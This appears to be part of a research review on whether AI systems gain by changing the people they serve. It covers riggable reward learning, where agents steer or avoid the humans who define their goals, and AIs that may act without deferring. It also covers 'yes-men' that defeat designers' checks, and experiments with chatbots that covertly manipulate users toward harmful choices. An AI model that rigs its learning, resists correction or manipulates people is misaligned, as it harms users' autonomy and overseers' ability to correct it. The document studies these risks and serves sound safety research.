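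An AI can defer less to a human who is better informed. In a variant with three equally likely versions, code of type A is worth 1 on version 1.0, −2 on version 1.1 and 3 on version 2.0. Code of type B is worth −5, 3 and 3. If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask, and the pair averages 1 point. If the human can see the full number, the AI should run type A code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3. The human can now safely approve type B code on version 1.1, but only if the AI asks solely about type B, so that the human can infer the type from being asked.

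In these examples, the AI decides without asking the human, either because its own choice is better informed than the human's answer would be or because not asking lets the two coordinate. If the AI could tell the human everything it had observed, always deferring would again be among the best policies. But Garber and colleagues show that when communication is limited, letting the AI send a few more messages can make it defer less.

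Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the AI's question reveals. More information can then make the human's decisions worse, so an AI that controls what the human sees may have an incentive to withhold some of it. Withholding information changes what people believe but not what they prefer. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

### Deferring to people and leaving them unchanged

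An AI that becomes certain of a fixed θ loses its reason to defer, but that certainty alone doesn't give it a reason to change anyone's preferences. If an assistant is certain the diner wants cake, and its objective uses that preference throughout, it may keep baking when she tells it to stop, but it gains nothing by making her prefer toast. It may have a reason to argue with her or hide the switch so it can finish the cake, but it would be doing so to influence her beliefs and behaviour rather than her preferences.

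An AI can also defer perfectly to people and still change them. The recommender that turned Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories could have had an off button on every page. Bob would have wanted to press it at the first step, but if he hadn't done so then, he wouldn't have wanted to later. Neth makes a similar point about social media algorithms, which could let users switch them off and still have an incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. His hotel example leaves out the possibility that proposing the hotel changes what the traveller wants.

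Low uncertainty is therefore most dangerous when combined with real-time reward. Real-time reward already gives an AI something to gain by changing people, and the AI loses less by changing them when it has little left to learn from them.

### Preferences that keep moving

If people's preferences kept changing, an AI could never finish learning what they want. It might then be more careful about actions it can't undo, since someone who is glad to be rid of her old oven today may want it back next year. Mayer tested whether expecting such changes makes an AI more cautious in an MIT master's thesis, *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (2024).

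The tests used worlds with two or four locations, in which a robot helped a human whose goal moved between them. The robot could permanently remove a route between locations. When the human acted at random or only approximately optimally, the robot removed more routes the more often the goal moved, which is the opposite of what the hopeful argument predicts. When the human acted optimally, the robot rarely removed any.

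An assistant that expects its diner's tastes to change may therefore be no more careful with her oven, especially if her behaviour is a poor guide to what she wants. Mayer's experiments also don't cover a robot that can influence the goal it is trying to learn, because the goal in them changed regardless of what the robot did.

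## When does uncertainty about preferences strengthen the incentive?

In the off-switch game, the diner's answer helps the assistant because it is evidence about a preference the assistant can't alter. Suppose the designers instead tell the assistant to serve whatever dish she names when asked. This is a different task, though the designers may not realize it, because her answer now determines which dish counts as right, and the assistant can influence her answer by choosing how and when to ask. An assistant that is unsure whether she wants cake or toast therefore has some freedom to decide which one it serves.

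### The gain from steering

Call each θ that the AI considers possible a candidate. A candidate's value, V, is the most reward the AI could earn if that candidate turned out to be the right one, and p is the probability that an honest inquiry would pick it. An AI that simply finds out the answer earns the average of the values, weighted by their probabilities. An AI that can bring about any answer it likes earns the highest value. Before any costs, steering therefore gains

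max Vᵢ − (p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + …).

Suppose toast is worth 10 to the assistant and cake is worth 1, because its cakes rarely rise, and the diner is equally likely to ask for either. If the assistant asks what she wants without influencing her answer, it gets 5.5 on average, so it gains 4.5 by steering her to toast. If both dishes were worth 5.5, the assistant would be just as uncertain about her choice but would gain nothing by steering her.

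The gain from steering grows with the probability that she will name cake, not with the assistant's uncertainty. Steering would gain only 0.09 if the assistant were 99% sure that she would name toast, but 8.91 if it were 99% sure that she would name cake, which is almost twice the gain at even odds. The assistant has something to gain because some of her possible answers are easier to satisfy than others and it can change which one she gives.

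Greater uncertainty can still strengthen the incentive to steer people's preferences by giving the AI more candidates to choose from, even though a wider prior made the AI more willing to wait for a human in the off-switch game. Suppose an AI has a list of equally likely candidate preferences, each with a value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 10. The average value is about 5 however long the list is, but the best of two candidates is worth about 6.7 on average, the best of nine is worth 9, and the best of 99 is worth 9.9. The gain from steering people to the best candidate, compared with the average, therefore rises from 1.7 to 4 and then to 4.9. Designers who add candidates out of caution may be adding preferences that are easier to satisfy, which would give the AI more reason to steer.

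Armstrong's post *Rigged reward learning* separates the incentive to steer from the ordinary incentive to learn. Suppose toast is worth 10 and cake is worth 1. An assistant that has to cook without hearing the diner's answer should guess toast, which earns 5 on average. Asking her raises the average to 5.5, and steering her toward toast raises it to 10. If both dishes are worth 5.5, guessing earns 2.75, while asking and steering both earn 5.5. The assistant has much more reason to ask in this second case, but no reason to prefer one answer to the other.

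Capability affects this gain in two ways, as it did in the cost model. Better baking reduces it, since an assistant that learned to bake cakes worth 9.9 would gain only 0.05 by steering the diner to toast. But steering takes skill at influencing people, and Armstrong and colleagues, whose 2020 paper is the main source for this theory, note that an agent may find it useful to get better at fooling people, especially as it becomes more powerful.

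### Learning that the learner can't push

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already trying to maximize it. In its example, a child choosing between banking and medicine will ask one parent and adopt whatever that parent says. Reward is easier to earn in banking, so the banker's reward function is worth 10 and the doctor's is worth 1.

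The paper defines a learning process as any rule that takes a complete history h of what the agent did and saw and returns a probability for each reward function R. This definition is broad enough to cover both careful inference and an agent that writes down its own reward and then reads it. The paper then identifies which of these rules deserve to be called learning.

A process is uninfluenceable if its answer depends only on facts outside the agent's control. Let μ stand for a possible environment, meaning a full account of how the world would respond to whatever the agent might do. An uninfluenceable process has the form

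P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum covers every possible environment. The history tells the agent which environment it is probably in, and the environment determines how likely each reward function is to be right. The history has no other bearing on R.

An agent with such a process can't shift its expected conclusion, for the same reason that nobody can plan to become more confident of a fact by looking into it. If the child gives banking a 50% chance and a parent's answer will settle the matter, the child's belief is equally likely to rise to 100% or drop to 0%, so the average is still 50%. In general, if an agent updates by Bayes' rule, its beliefs about μ after any course of action must average out to its beliefs beforehand. Its expected probability for R is therefore Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ), which doesn't depend on the agent's policy.

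A process is riggable if the agent's policy does change the expected conclusion. The child's rule of obeying the first parent to answer can be either kind, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" if it asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if it asks the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
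| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

The child in the last row has no uncertainty about the world. It knows exactly what each parent will say, and it chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

The middle row is harder to classify. The child can't change the average, but no fact about the parents determines the right career either. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain that banking is right, while one who asks the father becomes certain that medicine is. For the process to be uninfluenceable, that one environment would have to make both careers certainly right, which is impossible.

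Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Theorem 4 in the paper gives a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best policies. The new process may need a larger set of environments, and its reward functions may be odd. For the child in the middle row, if both parents would say "banker", the equivalent process assigns one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If they would disagree, it assigns an even mixture of the two. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell which of these environments it is in, so its expected reward function is the average of their two reward functions, which is the banker's reward.

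It can be hard to tell from a description whether a process is riggable. Armstrong's companion post, *Learning and manipulating learning*, uses the puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. Under one rule, it asks a guard at random and believes the answer. Under a second rule, it first makes certain which guard is truthful and then believes that one. The second rule is riggable, even though it sounds better. Suppose the AI is nearly sure that the red guard is truthful and will say "cake", but it finds death easier to supply. It can put off the final check forever, and it could also use the delay to take control of the guard.

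The first rule is proper learning, although it will often lead the AI to the wrong answer. When the AI hears "cake", it does learn that either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard is lying and people prefer death. An uninfluenceable process guarantees that the AI is learning about something outside its control, but the designers have to settle whether that is what people want when they write the rule.

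### Needless questions and convenient ignorance

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a small simulated grid. The agent starts with money one square to the north, a stethoscope one square to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. Reaching the money earns 10 if banking is the right career, and reaching the stethoscope earns 1 if medicine is. Until the agent has asked a parent, its learning rule treats the two careers as equally likely to be right.

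The agents learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. The researchers ran Q-learning 1,000 times for each setup. They treated the mother's answer as correct by definition. They compared the ordinary agent with one whose target was what the mother would have said if asked, which the agent couldn't influence.

| The parents' answers | Ordinary agent's best plan | Value by its own reckoning | True value | Value for the comparison agent |
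|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother always "banker", father always "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both always "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Ask the father and obey him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent takes four extra moves to walk over to the mother and hear an answer it could have predicted. It does this because, under its rule, banking doesn't count as certainly right until she has spoken. The comparison agent goes straight to the money.

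In the second row, the ordinary agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor". If it asks, medicine becomes the right career and it can earn at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, its rule still gives banking a 50% chance of being the right career, so it expects 4.9 from taking the money (half of 10, less 0.1 for the move). It therefore takes the money without asking, which earns −0.1 by the mother's standard. Armstrong's cake-or-death agent from 2015 avoided a question for the same reason.

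A Bayesian agent couldn't stay uncertain in this way, because being able to predict a trustworthy answer is as good as hearing it. Armstrong wrote in 2015 that an agent that knows what its values will be should have those values now. The 50% in the grid is instead a gap in the record that the designers' rule leaves open until a particular event occurs. An AI can benefit from that gap even when it can predict how the gap will be filled.

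The losses in the third row depend on the researchers' choice of the mother as the authority. The agent asks the father because he is nearer, and when the parents disagree it ends up with the wrong career. If the researchers had chosen the father, the same behavior would have been ideal. The question in the first row is needless under either choice, because going directly to the money is better by 0.4 whichever career is right.

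The experiment has 36 possible situations, and its rules and rewards come directly from the theory. It shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will find these strategies when they are the best available, but we can't infer from it how often the training of real systems creates rules like these. The simulated parents also have fixed answers, so the agent never changes anyone's mind.

### Losing by every standard

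The first row of the grid is an example of a more general fault. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. By the banker's standard, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 10. By the doctor's standard, asking the mother scores 0 and asking the father scores 1. Asking the father is better by both standards, but the child asks the mother because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor.

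A comment on Armstrong's post *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives a higher-stakes version. An AI's designers have ensured that asking before acting scores higher than acting without asking under every reward function the AI could learn. If the AI gives someone heroin without asking, it will see their ecstasy and conclude that heroin is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will conclude that heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking scores 2 higher under either conclusion, but the AI can foresee which conclusion each action will lead to. It prefers 5 to 1, so it gives the heroin without asking.

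Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process, when it follows its best policy, never chooses an option that is certain to be worse than another under every candidate reward function. Such an option is also worse under any weighted average of the candidates, and the agent can't change the expected average by choosing it.

Relabelling a process changes which reward functions it outputs, in a way that preserves weighted averages, but leaves the process otherwise unchanged. Their Theorem 7 shows that any riggable process can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy is, with certainty, worse than another policy under every reward function the agent could learn.

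The proof builds the relabelling. Since the process is riggable, there must be a point at which two actions, call them left and right, lead to different expected conclusions. Call those conclusions A and B, and assign rewards like these:

| | Agent goes left | Agent goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by conclusion A | 1 | 2 |
| Scored by conclusion B | −1 | 0 |

Going right is better by 1 in both rows. But the agent goes left, because it expects A and a score of 1 if it goes left, and B and a score of 0 if it goes right. The proof sets all the agent's other options to 0 as well, so none of them scores higher than going left.

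The theorem guarantees that such a set of rewards exists, but a given AI may not have one. Many riggable learners will have rewards under which steering does little or no damage. The theorem matters most to designers who hope to make a riggable process safe by testing it, because a process that behaves well with one set of rewards may behave absurdly with another.

### The average can hide the steering

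An agent can also manipulate a process whose average outcome it can't change. In an example from the same paper, a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess. After heads, the agent plays white and gets a reward of 1 if white wins. After tails, it plays black and gets the opposite reward. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded for a black win when it plays white and for a white win when it plays black.

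Flipping the rule doesn't change the odds. The agent has a 50% chance of ending up with the reward for a white win either way, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that flips the rule will earn its reward by losing, and losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. Against an equal opponent, and leaving draws aside, it would earn about 0.5 by playing honestly and close to 1 by flipping the rule. (An agent good enough to win 99% of its games would gain only about 0.01.)

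The gain formula gives the wrong answer here if it uses values calculated before the toss, when the two rewards look equally easy. Once the agent knows which side it is playing, one reward is much easier than the other. Designers who want to remove the incentive to steer therefore have to make the candidate rewards equally easy in every situation the agent might face.

Armstrong had met a similar problem in 2015 and proposed a stricter condition. No action may change the expected probability of a candidate, even given any fact, such as "the coin landed heads". The chess agent fails this condition because, after heads, the reward for a white win is certain if the agent left the rule alone and impossible if the agent flipped the rule. Armstrong wasn't sure how to build an agent that meets the condition, or whether the condition was too strict to be useful.

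*Rigged reward learning* describes a milder case, which it credits partly to jessicata. A household robot's owner will come home in an hour and set a switch to "tidy" or "cook", each equally likely. If the robot sets the switch at random now, the odds stay the same and it gets an extra hour of work done. The robot favors neither setting, but it ignores which one the owner would have picked.

The chess example also shows that Theorem 4 is weaker than it first appears. The theorem gives the chess agent an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same best policy, so the counterpart flips the rule too. This is possible because the counterpart allows environments in which the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the rule alone and tails if the agent flips the rule. No ordinary coin works like that, and *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the equivalence may need "impossible" environments.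 An uninfluenceable process is therefore only as good as the set of environments its designers start from. If they allow only realistic coins, the chess agent's process can't be described as uninfluenceable, and the definition correctly rules it out.

### Fanatics and yes-men

So far the AI has been influencing a person's answer. It can also change the person, and the calculation then helps predict what kind of person it would try to produce.

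The AI might create what Armstrong, in *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, calls an engineered fanatic, a person remade to hold one particular set of values. The AI's choice of values would depend on how the designers scaled the scores, as with the contented toast-eaters in the cost model.

Armstrong saw a possible warning sign in this. Designers could write several versions of "satisfy human preferences" that are equivalent for an AI that can't influence people, then check whether the people the AI ends up serving hold different values under different versions. If they do, the values probably come from the scoring rule. If the AI is learning honestly, the final values should come from the people and shouldn't depend much on which version is used.

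Designers can test whether an AI is changing people by comparing how they turn out under different versions of its objective, but the test fails if the AI makes people agree to whatever it suggests. Such people suit almost every version, because the AI can wait to see which values score highest and then suggest those. The designers would see the same sort of person each time, as they would hope to if the AI were leaving people alone.

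An AI can gain by turning someone into a yes-man even when it would gain nothing by turning them into a fanatic. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant doesn't yet know which dishes will be easy next year. Cake and toast are each equally likely to be worth 10 or 1, independently of each other. A cake fanatic, a toast fanatic and a diner with her own opinions are then each worth 5.5 on average. With a yes-man, the assistant can pick the dish after it sees which is easy. At least one dish will be worth 10 three times out of four, so a yes-man is worth 7.75 on average. As in the chess example, candidates that are equally easy to satisfy beforehand can still differ later.

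This probably makes yes-men the more worrying prediction for an AI with a long future and much still to learn about the world, since it would value the flexibility most. Armstrong's argument is informal, though, and leaves out how hard each kind of person would be to produce. Making someone willing to agree to anything might be much harder than making them like toast.

### What the answer depends on

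Rohin Shah objected that none of this should happen in an assistance game, because an AI with the best policy for a fixed θ can't expect to move its own beliefs in a chosen direction. Shah attributed steering to a split design like the one jessicata described, in which the part that acts has information about people that the part interpreting them lacks. Shah recommended that developers instead have the AI maximise expected reward under its prior.

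Armstrong answered in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. In the comments, he and Shah agreed on the central point, that the AI won't rig the process if the prior concerns things the AI truly can't influence. But Armstrong warned that many designs only appear to meet this condition. For example, an AI might start at 50–50 between cake and death and update on what the programmer says. This design has a prior and an update rule, but it is entirely riggable because the AI can influence the programmer's answers. Shah accepted that a bad prior could lead to bad conduct even without rigging, as in the heroin model.

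An AI might also influence people for reasons unrelated to learning. Armstrong's example is a medical AI that knows an operation would help a patient but isn't allowed to operate without consent. It has reason to persuade the patient even if its objective accurately describes what the patient wants. An observer who saw only the persuasion couldn't tell whether the AI was rigging a learning process or serving a fixed preference.

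A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* made a stronger version of this point against the whole approach. An AI could be certain from the start that its reward is the amount its teacher smiles. Its learning would be uninfluenceable, because nothing it did could change that conclusion, but it would still have a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Similarly, the recommender in Bob's case could be certain that its job was to maximise real-time reward, and would therefore show him conspiracy theories. Uninfluenceable learning removes the incentive to change people in order to change the AI's goal, but not any incentive that the goal itself creates.

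Making the process unriggable also conflicts with keeping it easy to correct. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, since the AI can influence those people. To avoid that, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The paper leaves open whether a process can be almost unriggable and still easy to correct.

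Uncertainty strengthens the incentive to change people when changing the diner also changes which θ the AI will count as right, and some candidates for θ will be easier to satisfy than others when the AI has to act. It weakens the incentive when facts the AI can't change determine which θ is right, and the AI treats what people say and do only as evidence of those facts. Changing the diner then makes the evidence less reliable without changing which θ is right.

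## Does influencing people get cheaper as AI improves?

Experiments on people can test whether changing them takes less effort as AI improves. Researchers rarely measure effort directly. They usually run conversations of roughly similar length and record how much people change, so if a newer model changes people more in the same ten minutes, each unit of change takes less effort. By that measure, the effort needed to influence people is falling, though not very fast. Most of the experiments record what people believe or choose, which may differ from what they want.

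### Bigger models and better-trained ones

Early work on model size and persuasion had people read a single message. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, 2024) found sharply diminishing returns to size. The best models of the time were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

Model size matters more in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 76,977 British adults, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points to the persuasive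 effect. Among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned in the same way, it added 1.83 points, which matches the figure of about 1.8 points in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the researchers found no reliable effect of size.

If a conversation moves people 10 points, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the cost of each point by about 15%. If the trend continued, halving the cost through scale alone would take about six tenfold increases, or a million times as much compute.

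Post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in compute. The researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would shift a person most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model rated highest. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, and brought one with only 8 billion parameters level with the older GPT-4o. Telling a model to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could.

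So influence gets easier mainly when someone trains or prompts a model to persuade, and general progress contributes less. Giving models details of someone's views and background added only 0.43 points, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites other studies that put the gain at about 3. In short political chats, then, knowledge that would help an AI serve a person did little to help it persuade them, but an assistant that has known someone for years might gain much more.

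### Against advertisements and experts

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 were about as persuasive as political campaign videos, which serve as a human benchmark. A chatbot and a video each raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points.

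Models from mid-2025 did better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that chatbots raised support on the same question by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a short video. Longer replies may explain some of the improvement, since the typical chatbot wrote 614 words in this experiment and 258 in the earlier one. Models of the same generation also differed, with Claude the most persuasive and Grok generally the least. Instructing GPT-4.1 to rely on facts made it less persuasive.

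Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points, and the AI moved people 4.6 points more than they did. The canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations, moved people 5.9 points less than the AI. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, which included seeing what the AI would have said in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

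The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human speed, about 50 words per message and a minute and a half to write each one. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 at human speed. The number of claims strongly predicted how persuasive both humans and AI systems were, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. If the AI's advantage comes mostly from making more claims, that advantage may not grow much further, because people can read only so fast.

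A persuader also has to get people's attention. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74, including the cost of getting voters to engage, compared with about $100 by traditional methods. They judged that traditional methods would be much easier for campaigns to scale up. A personal assistant already has its user's attention. The diner talks to hers every evening, so influencing her could cost far less than a campaign would pay to reach a stranger.

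### Advisers with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advisers that hid their aims, whereas political persuaders usually argue openly for a position. The 233 participants faced made-up financial or emotional dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones, and rated the options before and after talking to an AI. One AI tried to help, another secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same with a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

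In the financial dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time after talking to either manipulative AI. With the helpful AI, the rate was 28% according to the paper's results section, or 36% according to its abstract. In the emotional dilemmas, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative AIs and 13% with the helpful one. The list of tactics made almost no difference to how often people switched, so influencing them evidently took little expertise. But the experiment didn't compare weaker models with stronger ones, so it can't show whether influencing people takes less effort as AI improves.

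*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Some people talked to a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a model that had the goal but no such instructions, and a control group read cards slanted in the same direction. The researchers recorded changes in belief and whether people would sign a petition, consult an adviser or give up some of their bonus.

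In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the model with instructions contained a manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other, but the two models were about equally successful at changing beliefs and getting signatures. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. How often a model manipulates therefore doesn't reliably predict its success, and a developer who sees fewer manipulative replies from a new model can't conclude that it has less influence.

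The results also varied by subject and country. The AI influenced people most on investments and least on health, where, without manipulative instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's beliefs. Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The cost model uses a single figure for changing someone, so it leaves out this variation.

Experiments on people also lag behind the newest models. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-6.1-sol, but examined only what they wrote. Each model played a company's chat assistant with a hidden sales goal, such as getting a customer who was short of money to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen models pushed the company's goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money to do it. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the goal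 in at most 2.1% of its replies. A newer model can therefore be less willing to steer people, but we can infer little from its willingness about how well it would steer them if it tried.

### What people do to resist

Influencing people could get harder even as AI improves, if people get better at resisting. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI with a harmful hidden goal for advice. Some used an interface that flagged manipulative replies, highlighted the wording and explained what the AI might gain. Their beliefs moved 78% less toward the AI's goal than those of people without the interface.

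Simpler warnings don't work as well. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular readers chose an e-book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books had been secretly marked as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. With a chatbot that promoted them, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a clear "Sponsored" label reduced this only to 55.5%, a difference too small to rule out chance. When the chatbot was told to hide its intentions, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but they were much less likely to notice the persuasion.

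A defence also has to detect manipulation from the conversation alone. Jiang and colleagues' best detectors were 79% accurate at identifying whether a sales push exploited something the customer had disclosed, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't been trained on.

### Beliefs, choices and wants

None of this is direct evidence that AI changes preferences. The test for the diner was whether she would still choose toast over a good cake once she knew all the facts. The most persuasive political chatbots work by supplying claims, many about matters of fact, so they probably change mostly beliefs. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, prompts telling the model to appeal to people's moral values did worse than a plain instruction to persuade.

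AI can change what people do without changing what they want. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems asked people to sign real petitions, and in the second of two experiments a conversation raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most didn't produce the most signatures. The fact-based approach was among the best for attitudes and the worst for signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters, whom the AI had got to act on a preference they already had.

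The book experiment comes closer to measuring what people want. After choosing, each person could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between people the chatbot had steered and people who had used the search page. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points, so most of those who had kept a book still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship.

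That result passes part of the diner's test, because people knew about the steering when they chose the second time. But the alternative they were offered was a dollar, and the test requires it to be the book they would have picked on their own. Most people preferred the dollar to any book, so they may not have cared much which book they got, and steering someone between books they like about equally doesn't require changing their taste.

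The Google DeepMind study also hints that preferences are harder to change than beliefs, because the AI influenced people more on an investment task than on a health task. In the investment task, people decided how to split a sum to make the most profit, which is a question of fact. In the health task, they chose between options such as a fast-acting sleep supplement that might leave them groggy and a slower one with less risk, which depends more on what they care about. But Akbulut and colleagues suggest other explanations for the difference, including more persuasive cards and stricter safety training on health.

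| Study | What it recorded | Latest follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (19 models) | Agreement with a political statement | 1 month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (AI against experts) | Agreement with a policy; share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 5 to 10 months for attitudes; about 4.5 for donations |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (petitions) | Attitudes, signatures and donations | Same session |
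| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Support for a policy | 5 weeks |
| Sabour and colleagues | Ratings of options in made-up dilemmas | Same session |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs, stated preferences and small commitments | Same session |
| Salvi and colleagues | Choice of book; book or $1 | Same session |

But an AI may be able to raise its reward without changing preferences. If the cooking assistant convinces the diner that cake is bad for her heart, she may be satisfied with toast while still preferring the taste of cake. The evidence on beliefs is therefore directly relevant to an AI that maximises real-time reward, as long as the beliefs last.

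### How long the change lasts

Some of the effect lasts for weeks. A month after a conversation with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial change remained, and Chen and colleagues found that a little over half remained after five weeks. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after they had talked to an AI, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

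The AI also increased donations to Save the Children by more than canvassers did, by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus compared with 7 pence. About four and a half months later, people who had talked to the AI did not give a detectably larger share of a new bonus.

A point of lasting attitude change therefore costs about seven times as much as a point of immediate change. The cost model treated changing someone as a one-off cost, but at these rates it would be closer to a recurring one. An assistant that talks to the diner every evening could keep renewing the change, and could also use methods that these experiments left out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI agents could buy presents for the people they are trying to influence, or blackmail them. Nobody in these experiments had months of conversations with the same persuader, so we don't know whether repeated influence accumulates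 or people learn to ignore it.

### The falling cost of doing what people ask

Giving people what they want is also becoming easier for AI, perhaps at a faster rate than influencing them. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a human professional would need. Chen and colleagues report that the leading model in November 2025 could manage tasks of almost five hours, and that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. At that pace, it would have reached about 16 hours by November 2026.

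The choice between serving people and changing them, though, depends on how far AI still falls short of giving them what they want. Failure rates on standard tests give a rough measure of this. Between June 2024 and December 2025, the best models' error rate on graduate-level science questions fell from 46% to 7%. The share of real software problems they couldn't fix fell from 68% to 35%, and the share of research-level mathematics problems they couldn't solve fell from 99% to 59%. These are relative declines of 40% to 85%, and newer models have reduced the failure rates further.

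The cost of persuasion seems to have fallen more slowly. The rise from 13 to 20 points on the tuition question cuts the cost per point by about a third. In Britain, fact-based conversations moved people 10.6 points on average in the 2025 experiments and 13.9 in the first two studies of AI against experts, which cuts the cost per point by about a quarter. These comparisons are loose because the issues, models and conversation lengths differed. They also leave out any fall in the price of running a model, which would make both persuasion and service cheaper.

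If the shortfall in serving people really is shrinking faster than the effort needed to change them, capable AI systems will have less reason to change people, which is the opposite of the argument's conclusion. But the tests cover requests whose answers can be checked, where people's wants can largely be satisfied. They include nothing like the employees' rivalry over pay or Alice's conflict over food, and there seems to be no measure of whether AI is getting better at satisfying wants like these.

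None of these experiments compares the effort of giving people what they want with the effort of changing what they want. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes closest. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The same technology could therefore mislead people at least as easily as it could help them. But both chatbots changed people's beliefs about the funds, and presumably not their desire for a good return. A direct test would have an AI raise the same people's satisfaction by the same amount in two ways, once by meeting their wants and once by changing those wants. It would then compare the effort each took for weaker and stronger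 models.

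## Do systems trained on human feedback learn to change people?

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for. The argument about capable AI also depends on a system rewarded for satisfying people learning on its own that changing them raises its score. Researchers have tested this on recommender systems and chatbots, usually with simulated people. Many of the results show effects other than a change in what people want.

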